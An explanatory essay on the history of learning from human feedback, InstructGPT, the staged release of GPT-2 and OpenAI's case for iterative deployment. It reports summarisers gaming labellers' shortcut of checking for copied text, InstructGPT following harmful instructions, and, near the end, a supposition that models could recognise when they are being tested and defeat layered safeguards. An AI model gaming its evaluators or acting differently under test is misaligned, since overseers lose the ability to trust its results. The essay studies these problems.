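The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model quickly learned to write only such text, however innocent the opening was. The researchers were asleep and found the problem only after training had finished. They suggested that a mechanism like the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line could have prevented it by letting a labeller halt the training.

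The mistake was so bad because the reward model had learned people's preferences well. A system with a good model of what people dislike can produce exactly that if one sign is wrong. Oversight failed too, because the labellers could presumably see that something had gone badly wrong but had no way to stop it, and the people with the authority to stop it were not watching. Most of the harm fell on the labellers, who had to read the text. Everyone could then discard the model and start again, which would not be possible after failing on a first critical try.

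### Summaries that copied

Summarising produced a less obvious failure. After training on 60,000 human choices, the models had become what Ziegler and colleagues called "smart copiers". They copied 71% of the sentences in their summaries whole from the source for Reddit posts, and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones by 96% to 4% for Reddit posts and 84% to 16% for news. But they slightly preferred the source's first three sentences, copied by a trivial program, to the trained model's summaries.

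Copying helps accuracy because a sentence copied from the source is usually still true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found the copying model accurate in 26 cases for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, which may explain the model's behaviour.

This cannot fully explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to a good human summary. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers took a shortcut by checking whether a summary copied the text, which is quicker than reading a paraphrase carefully to see if it is accurate. The model then learned to pass that check. The fault resembles the robot hand's, but nobody could see it in a short clip, and a high approval rate made the experiment look like a success.

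The researchers also had doubts about their own measurements. The same labellers trained the model and evaluated it, so a good score showed that the model pleased them, but not necessarily that it did what the researchers wanted. Judging the texts was hard for everyone. When two researchers each chose the best of four texts, they agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guesses.

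Collecting feedback continuously, as in 2017, had made these problems harder to catch. By the time Scale AI identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have been trained on some of that person's choices. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting data in batches and checking it between them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) adopted this approach for summarising Reddit posts. The researchers first trained a model on existing summaries. They then collected people's choices between pairs of summaries, fitted a reward model to those choices and used it to train the summariser. They could then repeat the whole cycle.

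Later work extended the method to summaries of whole books. This was useful practice because labellers cannot easily judge a summary of a book they have not read, just as people will have trouble judging the work of systems that know more than they do. Up to this point, the burden still fell on labellers and researchers.

### InstructGPT and its customers

By 2020 OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, a much larger language model with 175 billion parameters. Customers' software could send the model a prompt and receive text back through an application programming interface (API). GPT-3 was good at continuing text but often poor at doing what people asked. For example, when researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with more suggestions for stories. This was a reasonable continuation, because a web page that contains one writing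 exercise may well contain others, but it was useless to someone who wanted the story.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the method from the summarisation work, by then called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to fix this. The largest of the resulting InstructGPT models did write a story about the frog.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after testing how well they could recognise harmful or sensitive text. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs, so this was a quick way to collect comparisons for the reward model. Finally,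 the researchers trained the model with RL on 31,000 prompts, with a penalty for moving too far from the model that imitated the contractors.

Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried an earlier InstructGPT model on a web page called the Playground. OpenAI notified them that it might use their data for training. The researchers did not use data from customers' finished products and removed personal information from the training prompts. To start the process, they had asked the contractors to write prompts, because customers seldom gave the ordinary GPT-3 plain instructions.

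Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples that showed it how to follow instructions. A separate group of contractors who had not trained the model had similar preferences. The result also held on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

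On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as a summary, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but was no better without that request. When explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3. It showed no improvement on two tests of social bias.

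Training a model to give answers people preferred did not always make it more truthful. Most of the InstructGPT models did better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat falsehoods. But the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size, even though contractors had preferred its answers to those of the full-size GPT-3.

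Some of the remaining faults probably came from the feedback. When someone asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories and attributed them to experts. It also didn't clearly say what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues thought the model hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward humility. They had also put helpfulness first during training, but asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They said that deciding when a model should refuse a user would involve difficult choices, and they left those for later.

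These results describe models that are now several years old, and post-training, as this stage is now called, has since changed. A model can choose the better answer in place of a person, as in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024). Some methods learn from choices without fitting a reward model, as in *SP3O* (2026). Developers also use RL on mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can check.

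### The case for working on present systems

Ouyang and colleagues defended their approach to alignment research as well as their results. They worked on current models "instead of focusing abstractly on aligning AI systems that don't yet exist" because experiments on current models showed them what worked and what did not, which they considered essential for improving their techniques. Christiano's essay starts from a similar premise, and he co-wrote the paper, though he had left OpenAI by the time it appeared.

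"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", the InstructGPT paper, conceded that its researchers were "not directly facing alignment problems that occur only when aligning superhuman systems". This is a large concession because InstructGPT could not plan to resist correction, and contractors could usually tell whether it had followed an instruction. An experiment under those conditions cannot show what RLHF does to a system that can deliberately mislead its judges. The paper argued that learning to do RLHF well was still worthwhile because several proposals for aligning superhuman systems use it as a component. That is a reason to expect some transfer, but it depends on whether those proposals work.

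Their evidence on efficiency was stronger. Training the largest InstructGPT model with RL took 60 petaflop/s-days (a measure of total calculations), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. RLHF did make the model worse at some standard language tests, which they called an "alignment tax", but they recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text. Christiano had hoped for methods efficient enough that developers would have little reason to avoid them, and RLHF met that standard for current models. It also made the models better products, so even a company that cared nothing about future systems had reason to use it.

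The customers' prompts gave the researchers information about how people used GPT-3 that was hard to get elsewhere. They fine-tuned other copies of GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time. Many tasks in the public collections, such as classification, had answers that a computer could mark. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what API customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

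This is evidence that contact with users can improve alignment research. But the customers mainly supplied prompts, and hired contractors judged the answers. A limited trial with a varied group of volunteers might have produced similar prompts. The paper did not compare the two or measure what happened to people who later relied on the model's answers.

### The experiment becomes the product

In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default language model for its API customers. Ouyang and colleagues considered use by real customers an advantage, because earlier alignment research had mostly consisted of theory, small artificial problems and public datasets. Earlier failures of the method had led to a robot hand that only seemed to hold an object, or to labellers spending a night reading unpleasant text. A failure could now put a false statement in a customer's product, whose readers might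 not know that an AI had written it or how OpenAI had trained the model.

A small and unusual group of people shaped the model. The contractors mostly spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. For most of the project, OpenAI chose API users from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, which biased the selection towards the company's own networks. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group for a particular use.

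"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", the InstructGPT paper, noted that customers and their users can want different things. A business might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which may not be what its users want. Contractors ranking answers could not see where a text would appear or whom it would affect. In most cases InstructGPT followed instructions even when this could cause harm, so people who had never used the model could also be harmed.

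## Was the staged release of GPT-2 practice in caution or practice in deployment?

Three years before it made InstructGPT the default model for its customers, OpenAI had to decide whether to release GPT-2 at all. It released the model in four sizes over nine months. In 2025, the company and Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, publicly disagreed about the purpose of the staged release.

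OpenAI's main worry in 2019 was that people would misuse a model that did roughly what they asked, while Christiano's was that a system would pursue the wrong aim. The staged release of GPT-2 is therefore better evidence about how to release a model than about how to align one.

### What OpenAI held back in February

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the full model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages. On familiar topics such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, it produced reasonable text in about half of its attempts. It also made errors, such as sometimes describing fires burning under water.

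OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model's weights, the trained parameter values needed to run it, along with the training text and training code. It published a technical paper, some code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model. It was worried that people would use the full version to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or produce abuse and spam in bulk. It had already fine-tuned GPT-2 to write Amazon reviews with a chosen star rating.

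OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that AI researchers would eventually need rules about what to publish, as researchers in biotechnology and computer security already did, and hoped GPT-2 would serve as a case study. It knew other groups could reproduce the model, but thought withholding it would limit how many did so at first. It promised to discuss the policy again in six months, but did not promise to publish the larger versions.

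80,000 Hours interviewed three of the people involved on the same day, in *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, compared the announcement to a lawnmower company starting its publicity by saying that its mower sometimes leaks oil. He hoped this would lead to better press coverage of the risks. Brundage pointed out that other researchers had withheld models before, but he thought OpenAI differed in openly giving misuse as its reason and in trying to establish a norm for other laboratories.

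### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in May, in an update to the February announcement. It meant publishing a family of models gradually, so that people had time to study each one and discuss its effects before the next. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, gave the full sequence:

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the newly published model | What else OpenAI published |
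|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, part of the training text and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report and a model legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

In its first posts, OpenAI gave slightly lower parameter counts for the three smaller models, such as 117 million for the smallest. It released the last model on 5 November, the date of Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

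Each release decision depended partly on what others could already do. In May, OpenAI judged that the 355-million-parameter model was riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the largest, and that many groups could train a similar model. By August, it had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters.

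OpenAI gave four institutions early access to the larger GPT-2 models. Cornell studied whether GPT-2's writing could fool people, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting text from versions of the model that had been trained further. Under the standard agreement, partners had to report on their research every four weeks and send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds.

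### What OpenAI learned

The Cornell researchers, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, found that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had first picked out the better samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign might. In a later study without this selection, readers who noticed errors in a story often explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

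OpenAI wrote in August that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models. By November it had credibility scores of 6.07 out of ten for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million and 6.91 for the largest. The small gain between the last two made OpenAI more willing to publish the largest model. Judging a release by how much it adds is sensible when a similar model is already public. But a developer who looks only at the latest step can approve a long series of small increases without deciding whether the total is acceptable.

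The Middlebury group fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and got it to produce propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the largest model about 95% of the time. The company did not think this was accurate enough for a detector to be used on its own, and had suggested in August that detectors might need to be at least 99.9% accurate in practice. For example, if 100 of 10,000 posts on a website are machine-written and a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind, it catches 95 machine-written posts but wrongly flags 495 human-written ones. At 99.9%, it would wrongly flag only about 10.

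Solaiman and colleagues also tested whether a detector trained on one model's output worked on another's. In one comparison, a detector trained on the smallest model's output was right 99.3% of the time on that model but only 79.3% on the largest. A detector trained on the largest model's output was right about 96% or 97% of the time on every size. Someone who had studied only the weakest model would therefore have trusted detection too much. OpenAI had partly avoided this problem by publishing sample texts from all four models in May, so outsiders could train detectors on the largest model's output without having the model.

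OpenAI looked for direct evidence of misuse by monitoring public forums where people had organised disinformation or harassment before. It saw some talk of using GPT-2, mostly after the first press coverage, but the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. The talk had declined by mid-May, and in November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this method could not rule out work by governments or sophisticated criminals, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

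### Hype, secrecy and a student's copy

Many academic language researchers disliked the February decision. A day later, Howard (2019) summarised their main complaints in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*: the model was nothing special, and OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except for publicity. In posts that Packt Hub collected, Anima Anandkumar accused the company of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. Mark Riedl thought withholding the model made it look more important while preventing anyone from checking the results.

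The second complaint is the stronger one. If outsiders cannot run a model, they must rely largely on the developer's word about how dangerous it is. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* described a case study by a researcher named Newman, who found that staging made independent evaluation harder and delayed useful work. After the release, a doctor at Imperial College London took only 24 hours to adapt GPT-2 to write scientific abstracts. OpenAI's partnerships reduced the access problem for four institutions, but OpenAI chose the institutions and could review what they published.

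Others defended the decision. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, argued that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that AI research could not continue sustainably unless researchers considered how people would misuse their models.

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, tested the policy more directly. He tried to build his own copy of the full model, using free computing from Google, about 200 hours of his time and €600–800 of his own money. He announced that he would publish it on 1 July and invited people to change his mind. According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong discussion named after his later essay, an hour's conversation with three OpenAI staff did not persuade him, but he changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of MIRI. He still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2 itself.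 "This isn't just about GPT2", he explained. He thought that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that by then researchers needed to be used to respecting one another's safety concerns.

Leahy's copy turned out to be weaker than even the small model OpenAI had already published, so one commenter called his restraint purely symbolic. The commenter was right, and that makes the case a clear example of rehearsal, since almost all the value of holding back lay in the precedent. Two researchers at Brown University took the opposite view and published a similar model in August, partly to show they could.

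### The argument of March 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI explained the episode in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment, when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If so, developers could only practise for that moment by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, and thought the way to make each one safe was to learn from the one before.

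Brundage had taken part in the GPT-2 decision and had since left OpenAI. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes posts in which he praised most of the statement but rejected this part. OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which he considered entirely consistent with its later policy of iterative deployment. He also denied that any of the caution had depended on AGI arriving suddenly.

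The 2019 record supports Brundage on the question of motive. OpenAI justified its caution by citing the risks of fake news, impersonation and spam, none of which requires a sudden jump in AI ability. In an 80,000 Hours interview on the day of the announcement, Brundage criticised the idea that AI would be no big deal until it suddenly became a huge one, and said he saw increasing evidence for "a more sort of gradual world". His view therefore predates the later argument by six years.

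The interview is weaker evidence about his colleagues. Leahy learned from his conversation with OpenAI that its staff had discussed the release much more than the announcement suggested, and some of them may have been thinking of AGI arriving suddenly. The company's 2025 statement includes no document or example to support this.

OpenAI was right that GPT-2 had partly been practice for stronger systems. In February 2019 it described its release decision as a possible early case of safety concerns that it expected to grow. The evidence from November is clearer. Other groups had released larger language models since August, so there was less reason to hold GPT-2 back, but OpenAI kept to its staged release to give developers of "future powerful models" a complete test case. It had reason to practise even if it didn't expect a sudden jump, because with gradual progress it would still have to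 make the same kind of decision about each model, and the later ones would be more dangerous.

Brundage's account is also a little too simple. The release was clearly incremental from May onwards, but in February OpenAI had declined to publish the trained model and offered a small one for research, with no schedule for the rest. In November it referred to its "original staged release plan", but it had not announced such a plan at the start.

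The staged release of GPT-2 also anticipated only part of iterative deployment. Solaiman and colleagues used what they learned from the smaller models to decide what to do with the larger ones, but OpenAI had already trained all four, so the lessons affected only when it published them and what documentation and detectors came with them. OpenAI says that under iterative deployment it also uses what it learns to make the next model itself safer, and the GPT-2 stages could not test whether this works.

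The lack of visible misuse doesn't prove that the caution was excessive, either. OpenAI did most of its monitoring while the largest model was unavailable, so it could expect to see little misuse whether the model was harmless or withholding it had helped. In a retrospective five years after the release, quoted by Willison, Clark warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, because people are bad at judging the scale and severity of those risks. His criticism applies whether AI progress is sudden or gradual.

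### Why the history matters

If the staged release of GPT-2 was practice in caution, OpenAI had practised withholding a finished model because of harm that nobody had yet observed. Opening ChatGPT to everyone in 2022 then looks like a reversal for which the company needed a new reason. But ChatGPT continued the same policy on a larger scale if GPT-2 was practice in deployment, with the early limits only the first step towards publication.

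Brundage cared about the difference because it could affect future decisions. He feared that if OpenAI treats its caution in 2019 as the result of a mistaken theory, anyone who wants to delay a model will need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and the company will otherwise keep shipping. The burden of proof was closer to the reverse in 2019, when OpenAI held GPT-2 back without having to prove that it would cause harm, and looked for signs of misuse before publishing the larger versions.

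But the 2019 release was a fairly mild test of restraint. OpenAI wrote in August that partners' findings or misuse of the current model could change its plan for the largest one. The partners found that readers believed GPT-2's text and that extremists could adapt the model, and OpenAI published the largest version anyway. OpenAI may have been right, given how little the last step added. Still, it practised delaying a release but not cancelling one, which a developer with a much more dangerous model might need to do while competitors and customers wait.

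### A looser meaning of "staged release"

In May 2019 staged release meant publishing smaller models before larger ones, but the term soon covered other practices. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) defines it as releasing a system in stages over a predetermined time, and includes Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. In 2022 the company first let people use the model on its own computers and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. By 2025 Nolan was using "staged deployment" to mean letting a small group of internal testers try a model before a larger set of users.

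Staged release, internal testing and hosted access provide different evidence. The first version of GPT-2 that OpenAI released was a weaker model, so early users could not reveal a danger that only the largest one had. Internal testers can use the full model, but there are few of them and they may not behave like the public. A hosted service can reach many more people, and the developer can still withdraw it if something goes wrong. OpenAI could not take back GPT-2's weights once it had published them, so it had a stronger reason to wait than a company opening a service it can switch off.

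## How did OpenAI argue that releasing models makes them safer?

OpenAI developed its argument for releasing models in blog posts over about five years, usually while announcing or defending a product. At first it hoped to learn how customers might misuse a model. It later claimed that release also helps researchers align models, and by 2025 it was applying this claim to AGI.

### What paying customers could teach

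Anyone who downloaded GPT-2 in 2019 could do what they liked with it. OpenAI kept more control over GPT-3, which it began offering through its API the following year. OpenAI (2020) said it was starting with a private trial because it could not anticipate everything people would do with the model. It reviewed each customer's application before it went live and could cut off anyone who used the model for spam or harassment.

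OpenAI gave funding as its first reason for selling a product. It also thought powerful AI would be hard to deploy safely, and it wanted to learn how to handle future systems by seeing what problems arose when customers used a real one. This reasoning contains much of the later argument, but OpenAI was concerned with how customers would use a model rather than with the model's own aims.

Brundage and seven colleagues claimed in OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that nearly two years of deployment had taught them "far more than would have been possible through research alone". For example, they had worried most about disinformation. Earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand, so OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could write at once. A pilot study of longer text showed that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules. Meanwhile,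 people were using GPT-3 to advertise dubious medical products, which OpenAI had not planned for much.

In August 2022, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu extended the argument to alignment in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*. They valued the API as a "rich feedback loop" that showed how well their alignment methods worked on tasks people would pay for. For instance, some customers found InstructGPT much less creative than the original GPT-3, which OpenAI had not noticed when it ran the model on public benchmarks. This fault is fairly mild, and a company would want to know about it even if it had no interest in alignment.

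Leike and his colleagues also thought they could probably build systems aligned well enough to speed up alignment research "even without fundamentally new alignment ideas". Christiano had been less optimistic in 2016, when he thought good ideas had to come before experiments.

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, calling it the latest step in the company's "iterative deployment of increasingly safe and useful AI systems" (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI said that lessons from GPT-3 and from Codex, a model that writes code, had shaped ChatGPT's safeguards. It hoped users would report problems it did not yet know about, and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits. It planned to apply what it learned to more capable systems.

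### "One shot to get it right"

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for deploying weaker systems first to "minimize 'one shot to get it right' scenarios". Bostrom had argued in 2002 that people could not use trial and error on dangers that might destroy humanity. Altman accepted that the risks could be that serious, but hoped people could make most of their mistakes while the systems were still weak. He also thought a gradual transition would give them time to adapt the economy and pass laws.

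Altman originally wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that development after the first AGI could be slow or fast, in a passage that survives in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum. He added that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. They reasoned partly that if AGI arrived early, there would be less spare computing power in the world, and so less room for it to improve suddenly.

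In this version of the argument, releasing models also served to spread out change for the public. If a laboratory improves its models in private for years and then releases the result, the public experiences a jump even though progress inside the laboratory was smooth. Releasing each model along the way avoids this, unless one model is suddenly far more capable than the last.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) argued for releasing models because "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". OpenAI thought that even extensive testing could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its models, so it planned to release them to steadily more people. Aleksander Madry, who worked on catastrophic risks at OpenAI, made a similar case to the US Senate, crediting iterative deployment with much of the company's understanding of AI safety.

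The claims became stronger in 2025. In April 2023, OpenAI had called learning from real use "a critical component" of making AI safer. In *Reflections*, Altman (2025) called gradual release "the best way to make an AI system safe". In March, OpenAI explained why by contrasting sudden with continuous progress, the same contrast that had led to its dispute with Brundage over GPT-2. If progress is continuous, it argued, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In December, Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that he considered iterative deployment one of the company's best decisions and believed it had become the industry standard.

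### The argument in six premises

OpenAI did not set out its argument as a list, but the posts together rely on six premises:

1. Strong AI will resemble present AI closely enough for people to learn about one from the other.
2. Progress is continuous, so dangerous abilities will arrive through many similar steps.
3. Real use reveals failures that laboratories miss.
4. These failures are small enough for people to correct.
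5. The lessons reach the next model in time to make it safer.
6. Society adapts as the models improve.

The conclusion is that releasing each model makes the next one safer and leaves the world better prepared for it. The second benefit is partly independent of the first, because society could adapt even if developers learned nothing about alignment. But the next model will be safer only if all the other premises hold. For example, if users discover a serious fault that the developer does not know how to correct, the next model will probably have it too.

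### How much comes from 2016?

The premise that strong AI will resemble present AI comes from Christiano's essay, which treats it only as a possibility worth preparing for. By January 2025 Altman was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". OpenAI also relies on a closer resemblance than Christiano did, because it expects solutions as well as problems to carry over to later systems.

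Christiano's "Prosaic AI alignment" leaves open whether progress is continuous. A system built without new ideas can still arrive suddenly, for example if a company runs a known method with 100 times as much computing power. Someone could therefore agree with Christiano about prosaic AGI but reject OpenAI's 2025 view that progress is continuous.

OpenAI released ChatGPT partly to find problems it was unaware of, but Christiano's essay was less hopeful about what people would learn from a working system. He defined prosaic AGI as AGI that would not turn up any "unknown unknowns", and he doubted that even a finished AGI would show researchers how to align it.

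These views are partly compatible, because learning that a model has a fault is different from learning how to remove it. If thousands of users report that a chatbot invents legal cases, the developer learns what to work on and whether a new version is better, but may not learn how to train a model that never invents anything. Releasing models is a good way to find faults, but Christiano thought alignment lacked knowledge of how to remove them.

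Christiano accepted that people could control weak systems, but he expected control to become much harder once the software was far more powerful than its owners. His essay therefore supports the premise about small failures for early models, but gives a reason to expect that the premise will no longer hold later. He did not say when that would happen.

The essay also leaves open whether lessons would arrive in time, though he warned that alignment research had an unpredictable and possibly long timetable. GPT-4 shows how tight the timing can be. OpenAI spent more than six months making it safer after it finished training, and subscribers were already using it by 5 April 2023, so training must have ended by early October 2022, at least about eight weeks before ChatGPT opened. ChatGPT's users therefore could not have affected the original training run, but OpenAI could still use answers they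 had marked as wrong to improve GPT-4's accuracy. It reported that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content.

Christiano said little about how society would adapt. He thought people would eventually have to learn to live with technologies that reward anyone who abandons caution, and that they could not yet do so reliably.

### Four things people call deployment

OpenAI's argument often treats "deployment" as one activity, or contrasts it with work in a laboratory. A developer can also let its own staff use a model for practical work, or give access to selected outsiders, before it releases the model generally. These choices produce different evidence:

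| Activity | Misalignment | Misuse | Social effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study in a laboratory | Researchers can repeat a failure and test a remedy | Testers can try the attacks they think of | Small experiments, such as whether readers believe a text |
| Internal deployment | Staff meet faults during long, practical tasks | Little evidence, since staff are few and the company knows them | Changes in one company's work |
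| Access for selected outsiders | Customers and experts bring tasks the developer lacks | Specialists look for attacks, and defenders can prepare | Early signs from a few occupations |
| General release | Very rare faults appear, along with faults that affect unusual users | The developer sees what real abusers do | Effects on jobs, schools and politics, if somebody measures them |

Laboratories can now learn some things before releasing a model that they once could learn only by releasing it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to test a new model in realistic conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method uses real conversations with the users' identities removed, and in tests with GPT-5 models it correctly predicted trends in errors 92% of the time.

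This weakens the claim that only a new release can reveal how a model behaves in practice. But the conversations come from people who used earlier models, so the lab still depends on past releases. These conversations may also be a poor guide to what people will do with an ability that no earlier model had. In a separate post, OpenAI acknowledged that outside evaluators generally cannot see such conversations because they are private. Outsiders therefore miss much of what the company learns from a release.

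OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited use of a model by the company's own staff had revealed failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, made changes and then restored limited access. It thought this supported iterative deployment. The episode does support the idea that practical work reveals faults that tests miss, but it gives less support to releasing a model to the public, because OpenAI found these faults through internal use.

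Much of the early evidence about misuse also came from selected outsiders. OpenAI chose the API's first customers and was still working through a waiting list when it found it had worried too much about long texts. Selected access can also help people prepare for a dangerous model. In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) suggested giving operators of critical infrastructure early access so that they could improve their defences first. Security researchers do something similar when they keep a flaw secret until the software's makers have had time to fix it.

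General release has the clearest advantage for learning about social effects, because nobody can observe how a technology changes schools or elections when only a few hundred people have it. But releasing a model doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand its effects. Brundage and his colleagues wrote in 2022 that OpenAI's internal studies of social impact had "often raised more questions than answers". They had good reason to think that models already affected the labour market, but did not know what the net effect was.

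A developer that hosts its model, rather than publishing the weights, can also see some of the misuse and stop it. OpenAI said it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt government-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It could not have done this if the hackers had downloaded the weights and run the models themselves.

### The best case for release

Some faults are so rare that no test of a reasonable size is likely to find them. If a fault occurs in a fraction $p$ of conversations, the chance that a test of $n$ conversations includes at least one example is

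$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose a model gives one dangerous answer in every 10 million conversations. A test of 100,000 conversations then has about a 1% chance of including a dangerous answer. In January 2025 Altman reported more than 300 million weekly users. If each had one conversation a week, about 30 would receive a dangerous answer every week, and a few might report it. No laboratory could hire enough testers to have that many conversations, and testers who know the model well tend to ask different questions from the public.

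Finding the failure this way means that the same 30 people receive the dangerous answer. That may be acceptable if the worst result is a wasted afternoon, but if one failure could kill thousands of people, the developer has to find it some other way. The argument therefore works best when the developer can switch the service off, people can recover from the model's worst mistakes, and the developer gives more people access only as the safeguards improve.

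Keeping models private also has risks. A developer that never releases anything may keep making its models more capable, and other developers will probably do the same. Lawmakers and the public would then first encounter AI when it was already very powerful. One reader in the Alignment Forum discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* was sympathetic to this part of the case. The reader thought that if the danger is that people cannot learn by trial and error, it is not crazy to look for a way to make trial and error possible. But the reader was also suspicious of the profit motive and thought that ChatGPT had intensified the race between AI companies.

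OpenAI stated several limits to the argument. In August 2022 Leike and his colleagues warned that if AI development involved major jumps, most lessons from models like InstructGPT "might not be directly useful". They thought aligning the models on the API was much easier than aligning AGI, because people could still check most of the work customers asked for. They also hoped to use AI for alignment research, but worried that even the least capable model that could help might be too dangerous unless alignment had already been solved.

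In 2023 Altman wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, and that OpenAI would then significantly change its plans. He expected the transition to powerful AI to be fast in its final stages even if it began slowly. A fast final stage is a serious problem for an argument that depends on learning between releases, because developers would have the least time to learn when mistakes were most dangerous.

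By 2025 OpenAI considered lessons from earlier models or different training methods "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It said it might have to keep some future models in controlled settings or give them only to trusted users. It might even keep a model private and release only the tools or technologies the model had developed. These are substantial concessions, since under the strictest policy the public would never use the model.

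### Zvi Mowshowitz's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, responded to OpenAI's 2025 statement in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He thought the statement was mostly very good, and he agreed that releasing models was helpful on balance "at the current margins", with proper precautions. But he believed that OpenAI released models primarily for business reasons, and that it was essentially a coincidence that doing so was currently also better for safety.

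He mainly disagreed with OpenAI about continuity. He expected "phase changes" between models, where existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threat, though he did not expect AI to go from useless to superhuman in an instant. He thought that GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 (a model that reasons at length before it answers) might already have been such changes. OpenAI had itself called models like o1 a "new paradigm" in the same passage where it argued for continuous progress.

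This objection is hard to answer by pointing to steadily rising test scores. A model's abilities might grow smoothly until it can recognise when people are testing it, and tests that had worked for years could then become unreliable within one generation of models. Mowshowitz thought safeguards were quite likely to fail just as models became capable enough to make the failure dangerous, because greater ability would be a main cause of both.

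Mowshowitz had a similar worry about OpenAI's plan to use several layers of protection. If each of four safeguards misses 10% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are independent, only one dangerous action in 10,000 gets past all four. If the skill that defeats one safeguard also defeats the others, as many as one in ten could get through. He expected a crisis to be closer to the second case, which would leave much less room to correct a failure after release.

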